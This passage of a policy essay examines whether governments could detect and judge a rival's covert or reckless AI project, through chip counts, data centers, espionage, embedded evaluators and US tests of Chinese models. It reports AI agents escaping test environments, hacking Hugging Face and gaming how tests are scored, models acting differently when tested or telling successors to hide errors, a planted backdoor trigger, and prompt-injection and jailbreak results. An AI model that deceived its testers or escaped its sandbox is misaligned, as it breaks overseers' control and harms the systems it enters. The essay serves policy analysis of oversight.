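Counting chips gives a rough limit on how much remains unfound, which a search for buildings can't do. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably measured in H100-equivalents). Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.

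20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Of those 4.5 million chips, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

1 million ÷ 100,000 = 10 sites

The missing chips would therefore fill ten data centers of the largest size a state might be able to hide, or one nearly as large as Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If that figure is right, outsiders can identify the owners of about 95 percent of the world's AI chips, and the missing chips alone would not be enough for a secret government project several times the size of the largest known data center.

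But the count is not evidence of a hidden site, because many of the missing chips may be in universities and small companies that nobody has listed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data says that there is no comprehensive breakdown of the owners it groups as "Other".

The million is also a small difference between two large estimates. Epoch AI's *FAQ* attributes its figures for sales and owners to company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and media reports. If the total of 20.2 million were 5 percent too low, another million chips would be missing. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range spans 1.3 million, more than all the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

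Most importantly, a chip's owner can be known even when its location and use are not. If a government took over chips from a well-known company, the count would not change. The bound therefore applies only to chips without a known owner, and a covert project could also use some of the other 19 million. An American service looking for a covert Chinese site would have to consider every chip in China, including those in the 1.12 million that belong to legitimate companies.

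Chip counting could work much better if states agreed to track each new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. They also think no state can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Chips already sold would still be a problem because this tracking would not cover them.

### Known buildings and small experiments

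A government can run a secret AI project in a data center that everyone knows about, just as the Soviet Union ran secret projects in civilian institutes and Iraq ran them at the Tuwaitha research center. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large or very large data centers in 2023. A satellite picture of any of them would look much the same whether its chips were recommending videos or training a dangerous system. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often cannot find out which company is using a data center, because owners and AI developers keep their rental deals secret.

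Electronic eavesdropping is of limited help in finding a hidden AI data center. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. A service monitoring the site's external connections might see only modest, irregular traffic.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and the monitoring of known ones as separate tasks. Even a search that found every building would leave the monitoring undone. If exactly one of China's 633 sites housed a covert project, a method that always recognized it but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others would produce about 32 false alarms along with the real project. The 5 percent is invented, but a rival service would need a very accurate method, or an informant, to avoid a long list of false alarms.

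Research can take place on an even smaller scale. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind two large AI systems, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100 chips fit in a single server. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

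The other half of the methods took more computing, and a method is only one part of a finished system, so these findings don't show that a state could build a frontier system in a small, hidden facility. Industry researchers also say that many ideas work in small tests but fail on larger systems, so a project has to repeat its promising experiments with more chips. Scher cites evidence that several of the most important advances brought different benefits at small and large scales. He infers that researchers trying to advance the frontier would need more computing, which would make them easier to detect.

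A rival is therefore more likely to notice the large training run than the research that made it possible. If that research reduces the computing needed for a dangerous system, the run may become too small for outsiders to detect. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of computing holds back progress, so it is hard to say how soon that could happen. Scher also expects AI systems to do more of the research within several years. A project that used them this way would need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

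### Compared with enrichment plants and germ laboratories

The signs of AI computing resemble those of a nuclear program in some ways and those of a biological program in others.

| | Large AI data center | Centrifuge enrichment plant | Biological weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Very heavy, usually with large equipment outdoors | Much lighter | Similar to a hospital or vaccine laboratory |
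| Telling purchases | Advanced chips from a few makers | Centrifuge parts and special metals | Few, because most supplies have civilian uses |
| Physical trace of forbidden work | None comparable to uranium dust | Particles of enriched uranium | Few outside the building unless germs escape |
| Best evidence of purpose | Insiders, code and internal records | Insiders, weapon designs and highly enriched uranium | Insiders and internal records |

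A frontier-scale AI data center is probably easier to notice from space than a uranium enrichment plant or a biological weapons lab. The last stage of enrichment can fit in an ordinary industrial building, while the Colossus 2 data center needs as much power as a city. AI also depends on a narrower supply chain than biological weapons do, since many ordinary companies buy products such as growth medium.

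A suspected AI program is harder to confirm than a suspected uranium program, because chips leave no trace like the uranium dust that inspectors found at Kalaye Electric. The same chip can run both permitted and forbidden computations, which makes it dual use, like laboratory equipment. Small AI experiments resemble biological work even more closely, because their equipment is common and fits in an ordinary room.

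Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programs. Chips and data centers are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. That seems right for research but too pessimistic for the largest training runs, which need some of the world's most conspicuous industrial sites.

Rivals would also have less time to respond. The CIA needed about three years to become confident about Fordow, but companies now take less than two years to build one of the world's largest AI data centers on empty land.

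## Judging from outside whether an AI project is reckless or misaligned

A foreign service that finds a large AI data center can infer that a project probably exists. To judge whether the project is dangerous, the service also needs to know whether the developers are acting recklessly and whether the AI system's aims are misaligned, and these two questions require separate evidence.

### Two laboratories that look the same

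Two laboratories could have identical buildings, chips and staff, follow the same safety rules, and each train a system to write software. Yet one laboratory's system could have learned to get high scores by any available means and to hide this from its supervisors, without anyone there noticing.

A reckless AI laboratory can draw the same power and buy the same equipment as a careful one, so analysts could not tell them apart from satellite pictures or customs records. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that specialists solved it by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. No comparable measurement exists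 for an AI system's aims.

A service with a spy inside both laboratories could compare much more, starting with internal test results. These would differ only if the tests detected the hidden aim. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose a well-behaved system passes a test 95 percent of the time and a misaligned one passes 90 percent of the time. A service that initially put the chance of misalignment at 50 percent would still put it at 49 percent after seeing a pass.

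Bad results can mislead too, because a laboratory that tests more thoroughly finds more problems. While training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. A rival that stole the record of this would have learned of a real problem, but a less careful developer might have the same problem and no record of it.

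Incident logs show what a system did in ordinary use, so they are less easily distorted by a system that behaves well only during tests. But they are only as complete as the laboratory's monitoring, and a short log may mean that nobody was watching. Logs are better evidence of the laboratory's own conduct, because they show how staff responded. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, escaped its test environment during training. The state also alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes, on September 20, 2026, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

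Staff complaints would be the same at both laboratories, since nobody at the second has noticed anything wrong. In a real case, a complaint could be direct evidence of recklessness, but an employee's fears about a system's aims are weaker evidence because they may come from the same inconclusive tests.

The laboratories' model weights would certainly differ. These are the numbers a system learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. But nobody can reliably read a system's aims from its weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the numbers represent, but Fujimoto and Benz think the field's methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts would all accept. A thief could run and test the stolen system, but would face the same problems with testing as the developer.

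Anyone can examine a released product, and some governments already test foreign models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic ran their own misalignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. But the most worrying system may not be released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the main system involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. In April 2026, Lohn told a congressional commission that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

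### What the developer may not know

The second laboratory has no document describing its system's hidden aim, so a spy has none to steal. Real developers take seriously the possibility of misalignment they don't know about. OpenAI has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to look for misaligned behavior in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a system for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this includes failures "that our existing tests and monitors may have missed".

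A rival could in principle steal the weights and the transcripts of what the system did, apply better tests and discover something the developer had overlooked. METR's assignment suggests how much material this could take. Its staff will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of training and examine records of training, tests and monitoring. A foreign service would have to take much of this unnoticed and could not ask the engineers what it meant.

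### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorization. These incidents offer a rough test of who finds out when an AI system does something its developer did not intend.

The details come from IBTimes UK, including its second article, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case on July 31, and Press Trust of India covered the September case.

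| Incident | When it happened | Who reported it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered the systems of three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack became public | Between two weeks and five and a half months |
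| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | July 9–13 | Hugging Face, on July 16 | One week from the start |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training | September 20 | OpenAI, by September 25 | Five days at most |

The victim exposed the Hugging Face attack, and the developers reported the other incidents. None of these accounts credits a foreign intelligence service, so rivalry made no visible contribution to exposing the incidents. This is only weak evidence that no service knew about them, since a service that had noticed might have kept quiet to protect its source.

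According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier. On July 17, a spy reading OpenAI's conclusions about the incident would not have found this one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

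AI agents that break into other people's systems can leave traces with the victims, who have strong reason to investigate. A government could learn that a rival's AI system is misaligned by finding it on government networks. This method would not detect a system that misbehaves only inside its developer's organization.

A domestic official with legal powers learned of incidents at OpenAI that the public had not heard about. Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on November 16. By then, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If those figures are right, the public knew of about a third at most. The larger number comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the state's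 allegations.

The incidents also show that experts can disagree about a system's aims even after the event. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent had been looking for solutions to the test it was meant to be taking. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. The disagreement is narrow, since both explanations involve a system trying to do well on a test by improper means. But it arose even though the investigators had detailed records of an attack that had already happened, and a foreign service would usually have much less evidence.

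People also disagree about conduct. Bonta alleged recklessness, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI described the problem as misalignment and said every major AI laboratory had identified it. Both could be right, because a company can be careless with a system whose aims it failed to control. To decide whether one project was unusually dangerous, a rival would need to compare that project's safeguards with everyone else's.

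### How easily spies could get inside

A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found that security at American AI companies had improved but "remains completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks" (quoted in Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The researchers spent a year on the report and visited a data center with former special forces personnel who specialize in cyberespionage. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company had left one reported weakness unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

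Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, supports the general picture by pointing out that many of these companies are young and have little experience as targets of sophisticated spying. Their buildings may not protect them much either. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) observes that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same data center, and that buildings with several tenants hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Shah and Feldman warn that spies could exploit this sharing, but do not report a case in which one did.

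OpenAI has since announced tighter controls over its weights, so the Gladstone findings may overstate how vulnerable it is now. The evidence also concerns American companies, so it is little help in judging how easily an American service could penetrate a Chinese laboratory, as it would need to do to expose a reckless project there.

Electronic theft is probably best at obtaining files, such as test results and logs. An informant can explain what the files mean and report what managers decided not to write down. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, says that intelligence agencies should be interested in incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system, among other subjects. He worries that case officers, who recruit and run informants, would not recognize such information because it comes in unfamiliar technical language. He wants all of them to have basic training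 in AI.

Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, also thinks AI staff may have unusual motives for cooperating, because many are uneasy about their work. Some would respond to the argument that the West must win. Others care more about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, and might talk to a government they believed would handle the technology more carefully. This is his advice to recruiters, and he doesn't say how many people have cooperated for these reasons, but it fits the case of the Soviet germ weapons program, where the decisive source was a scientist who chose to leave.

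AI could make informants harder to use. Mulligan expects cheap cameras and automatic analysis of people's movements to make secret meetings riskier. Stories like Curveball's are also easier to make up now because, as Mulligan warns, a dishonest informant can use a language model to invent a consistent story and forge documents to support it.

### What whistleblowers can add

In the United States, an AI employee who wants to reveal a danger can go to a journalist, a regulator or an outside evaluator instead of spying for a foreign government. Many who would do so would still refuse to help a rival government, so the number of worried employees overstates how many informants a foreign service could recruit. But once a whistleblower speaks publicly, rival governments learn about the problem too.

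Speaking up can be risky for employees. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the employees shared. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear would reduce reporting whatever the reason for the firings.

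Scher suggests paying whistleblowers. An American program for reporting financial crimes gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone inside a secret government project, he suggests offering asylum that covers the whole family. These incentives would probably do more to expose conduct than aims that nobody has noticed, and large rewards may attract people who make up claims.

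### Security against visibility

The measures that protect an AI project from thieves also make it harder for rivals to see whether it is safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2020 paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes a general form of this problem. An arms agreement works only if monitoring reveals enough to show that a state is complying, but the same monitoring may weaken the state's security, for instance by showing an enemy what to attack. If no level of monitoring is both revealing enough and safe enough, the states will not agree. Iraq is one of their main examples, and Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would help the United States find him fits their argument well.

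AI makes the problem worse in one respect because, unlike an inspector counting missiles, someone who copies a model's weights leaves with the system itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, weights can fill terabytes, yet copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. A rival that stole a dangerous system to judge it would become its second owner, possibly with weaker safeguards.

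AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from RAND, whose top level is meant to withstand the most capable state services, some with more than a thousand staff. An American government AI project at that level might keep its machines in sealed buildings with no outside connection, divide information between teams and continually monitor employees for unusual behavior. These measures would hinder thieves, but also employees trying to pass on evidence of recklessness, as secrecy between departments did at Biopreparat.

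Anthropic said in October 2024 that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The sweeps are a sensible precaution against theft, but they also weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that lax security lets states watch each other's AI programs.

The conflict is only partial. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need only cover the most sensitive parts of a project, since most employees don't need to read the full weights. A developer could restrict access to the weights and still show outsiders its safety tests and incident logs. But *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, notes that information companies regard as crucial trade secrets can also be relevant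 to a model's risks. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a company rewarded a system during training to explain why it learned to cheat, and a competitor could use the same details to improve its own model.

### Evaluators invited inside

One way to ease this conflict is to show the secrets to outsiders who have agreed not to pass them on. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wanted them to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process, so his proposal covered both conduct and aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

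Evaluators had already tried a shorter version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw records of the models' reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered one month and ended on March 16. The first of Anthropic's unauthorized breaches dates from April, so a single review can go out of date quickly.

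Anthropic began to carry out its promise on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to CNA, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

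Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, although it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

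OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to examine agreed claims about particular models. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

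The table compares these arrangements with spying.

| | Foreign intelligence service | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | The service, as far as it can get in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Models and records | Whatever it can steal | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Explanations from staff | Only from informants | From inside the company, with access like an employee's | From employees OpenAI has approved |
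| Who decides what to publish | Its government | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using what employees say |

Evaluators should usually learn more than spies about a system's aims, because they can run new tests and follow up on strange results. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded OpenAI's models for working against their developers, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Even six evaluators with good access may not answer those questions, because a system that can recognize a test may do so whether an employee or an outsider runs it.

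Spies have an advantage over contracted evaluators in looking for what a company wants to hide, because the company can't restrict them with a narrow contract. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly address this. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo's team. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing, but not what it was.

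Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing good evaluators, but argues that it hasn't kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. That criticism seems right. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, though their arrangement is only weeks old and the real test will come when METR finds something Anthropic dislikes.

Gyges had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke its authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The ban on vetoes answers part of this criticism, but the evaluators still have no legal right to stay. Scher's example of American nuclear power plants is the clearest contrast. Since 1978, each plant has had full-time government inspectors, whom it does not choose.

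A foreign government would also have to decide whether to believe an American nonprofit that an American company had invited in. No one has invited evaluators to work inside a covert government project, so a rival would still have to rely on stolen files and informants to assess one.

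## Whether a rival would publicize a dangerous AI project, and what would follow

Suppose a service obtains a rival laboratory's internal logs, which show AI agents repeatedly escaping their test environment while managers keep the training run going. An informant confirms that the logs are genuine. The service's government then has at least five options, only two of which involve telling anyone.

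### Five options

Publishing works best when the laboratory depends on foreign customers or investors and officials can show the evidence without exposing the informant. It also embarrasses a competitor, which is the assumed motive for a rival to expose a dangerous project. But the laboratory will look for the leak and close it. Other developers will also learn from a public account of what the AI agents did that such a system is possible, and perhaps roughly how to build one. If the news frightens voters at home, they may demand that their own country's program move faster, much as American officials feared that exposing one covert nuclear program would lead neighboring states to start their own.

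A private warning is useful when the other government doesn't know what its own laboratory is doing. This can easily happen in AI, because companies do most of the work. The Chinese and US governments each have their own reasons to stop a domestic company from losing control of its AI agents. If the state itself is running the project in secret, it will probably deny everything, as the Soviet government did when Britain and the United States protested about its germ weapons program in 1990. A warning with enough detail to be hard to dismiss also helps the laboratory identify the informant.

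A rival that finds something useful in the logs can gain by copying it, but it usually has to keep quiet, because a warning would prompt the laboratory to improve its security. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) gives some idea of the demand for such secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts collected its models' answers to train imitations. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, which advocates American dominance in AI. Lohn thinks China's incentives to steal are more mixed, because Chinese developers compete mainly to spread cheap models widely rather than to build the most capable system.

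Sabotage makes sense when a government thinks disaster is close and has no time to persuade anyone. But it risks retaliation, and it leaves other laboratories free to make the same mistake. Some kinds could also increase the danger. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted text in public code collections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then trained its R1 model on that text, which created a hidden trigger that let the researcher bypass R1's safeguards. If an intelligence service tampered in this way with a system that may be misaligned, it could make the system less predictable.

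A government can also speed up its own project, which needs no one else's agreement and keeps its intelligence source secret. This makes sense if the government believes that finishing first would let it control the danger. Even states that had agreed to restrain themselves could respond this way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a scenario in which a state outside the agreement starts building a site for a training run as large as the agreement allows, and members need to be able to withdraw quickly enough to stay ahead of it. But going faster doesn't make the rival's project safer, and it leaves both sides less time to find faults in their own systems.

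### When a shared danger is enough to make a government warn

The best reason to expect a warning from a rival is that a misaligned system could harm the rival too. An agent that spreads through computer networks will not stop at a border, and a system capable of killing people everywhere would threaten the rival's own citizens. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would see its risks as comparable to those of nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading AI figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. However, governments have less often acted as though they held this view.

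Even a government that believes a rival's project is dangerous may prefer to copy it rather than expose it. Suppose the government puts the chance that the project causes a worldwide catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks a warning would cut this to 7 percent. If it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100, the warning is worth 3. Keeping quiet would let it copy a method worth 5 on the same scale, but its own copy might cause the same catastrophe.

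| What the government thinks caused the danger | Added risk from its own copy | Value of copying quietly | Value of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's carelessness | None | 5 | 3 |
| Partly carelessness, partly the method | 2 percentage points | 3 | 3 |
| The method itself | 4 percentage points | 1 | 3 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. A government has more reason to warn of a danger if it thinks its own project would face it too. If it blames the rival's carelessness, it can assume its own engineers would do better. Spies are also most likely to find carelessness, so their evidence will often make copying look safe.

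Evidence that an AI project is dangerous is often also evidence of a valuable capability. Agents that can escape a test environment can probably break into other networks, which intelligence services want to do. Lohn notes that American developers know of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that no one has yet fixed. A foreign service that learned of these flaws could warn the software's owners or use the flaws against them.

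The Manhattan Project, which Moscow copied in silence, is an imperfect precedent for AI. Soviet leaders did not fear that the American bomb would go off by itself, so they would have gained nothing by warning about its safety. With AI, a government might give a warning, but only after its intelligence service had copied what it wanted. That would still be better than permanent silence.

### American tests of Chinese models

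No government is known to have publicly exposed another's secret AI project as dangerous. The nearest examples are American reports on Chinese models that anyone could already use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests foreign models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also makes it responsible for assessing international AI competition.

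NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. In one test, the researchers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran harmful software. The researchers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards.

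CAISI has since published evaluations of other Chinese models. The table compares three of its reports, the last written jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Performance, cost, security, political content and adoption | Performance and cost | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
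| Main safety finding | The most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests after a jailbreak, against 8 percent for American models | None | Safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks |
| Main competitive finding | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind | Well below the best American models |

The report on DeepSeek V4 shows how much such findings depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American systems released about two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek V4 came close to the best American model on several public science and mathematics tests, but scored 44 percent to the American model's 78 on a private programming test. Private tests prevent developers from training on the answers, but they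 also prevent outsiders from checking the result. CAISI reduced this problem by choosing its tests in advance and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Its estimate is also close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind on average.

The joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came closest to a timely safety warning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. The report came out on July 23. The testers asked the model to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks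 by itself once someone had given it a way in.

The testers also cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that they had based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the report doesn't show whose safeguards were better. It made no recommendation about releasing Kimi K3's weights, and Moonshot released them.

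### Safety findings or competition?

American officials presented the first DeepSeek report largely as a victory. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". Hong Kong's South China Morning Post ran its article *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) under the label "Tech war" and highlighted the word "adversary".

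Yet the security findings had a factual basis. Earlier that month, DeepSeek's own researchers had acknowledged in *Nature* that attackers could jailbreak R1, although they rated its overall safety as moderate and similar to an older OpenAI model's. Lohn also cites the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. CrowdStrike is not a neutral party either, but anyone with enough computing power can download the models and repeat the tests.

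The safety findings therefore deserved attention, but the US government published them alongside prices, download figures and a cabinet secretary's boasts, which gave Chinese readers good reason to treat the whole report as advertising. The joint report on Kimi K3 was more restrained and had a second government's backing, though it still devoted more space to the American lead than to the weak safeguards.

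China has made similar accusations about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Lohn says the Communist Party's policy has apparently been to promote Chinese chips even if that causes shortages, so Beijing had a commercial reason to publicize the alleged risks whether or not they were real.

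### Why an accusation about AI is hard to prove

Other people could check these reports by testing the models, which would not be possible with an accusation about a secret project. An accuser with stolen logs would face three further problems.

Governments have not agreed on what counts as a violation by an AI developer. If inspectors find enriched uranium where a state declared none, the state has broken a rule it accepted. No comparable rule limits how many times an AI agent may escape before its developer has to stop. Finke points out that even states that wanted to limit AI might be worried about different dangers, such as rogue systems, military uses, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Governments sometimes even require behavior that others consider a defect. NIST faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, but Chinese regulations require AI services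 to uphold "core socialist values".

There is also no inspectorate to confirm a rival's accusation, since no international body has the right to enter an AI laboratory and read its logs. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, the head of an international monitoring network could at least report what its sensors had recorded.

The third problem is the evidence. Unlike a satellite photograph, a log from inside a laboratory may reveal who copied it, because only a few people could have opened that file on that day. If the service removes the details that could identify that person, anyone could have written the remaining text. The accused company can then call it a forgery, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

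Evidence from victims avoids much of this difficulty. If a foreign AI system entered a government's networks, that government could report the intrusion from its own records, as Hugging Face did, and other victims could look for matching traces. But this evidence appears only after an intrusion, which may be too late for the most dangerous systems.

### How much time there would be

Weapons programs often gave rivals years to be slow. The table sets some of the delays already described beside the pace of AI.

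| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the CIA's first sign of Fordow to public disclosure | About 3 years |
| From suspicion of Natanz to the first inspection | A little over 1 year |
| From Pasechnik's defection to the joint protest in Moscow | About 7 months |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale AI data center | 12 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind American ones | 7 to 8 months |
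| Fastest completed construction of a frontier data center | About 4 months |
| From Kimi K3's launch to the joint report | 7 days |

The construction times come from Epoch AI data that Finke uses to set a notice period for leaving an agreement. Finke recommends four months, so that members could respond to even the fastest known construction. That is less notice than most treaties require, and it would leave little time to check whether suspicions about the site were correct.

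CAISI's scores give a rough idea of how much can change during an investigation. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on its scale, about the level American systems had reached eight months earlier. The best American model it tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task:

3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

If the older system could solve a task half the time, the newer one would solve it about 93 percent of the time. If an intelligence service took eight months to confirm what a laboratory's system could do, the developers would probably have replaced that system by then. If it took three years, as the CIA did with Fordow, competitors might have built equivalent systems long before it finished. The danger would then no longer come from a single project that a government could expose.

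Capabilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. Only a few systems used to be able to complete the simulated attack used to test Kimi K3, but UK AISI and CAISI note that more can now. Exposing a dangerous laboratory would do little to recall a system that others had already copied.

An AI developer can stop much faster than a weapons program can. Iran could not dismantle Natanz overnight, while an AI company can halt a training run within hours. An early warning could therefore achieve more in AI than it did against a half-built enrichment plant, if someone with authority over the project believed it. Most of the delay would come from analysts checking the evidence, officials deciding whether to reveal it, and the other side deciding whether to trust them.

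### The US-China incident channel

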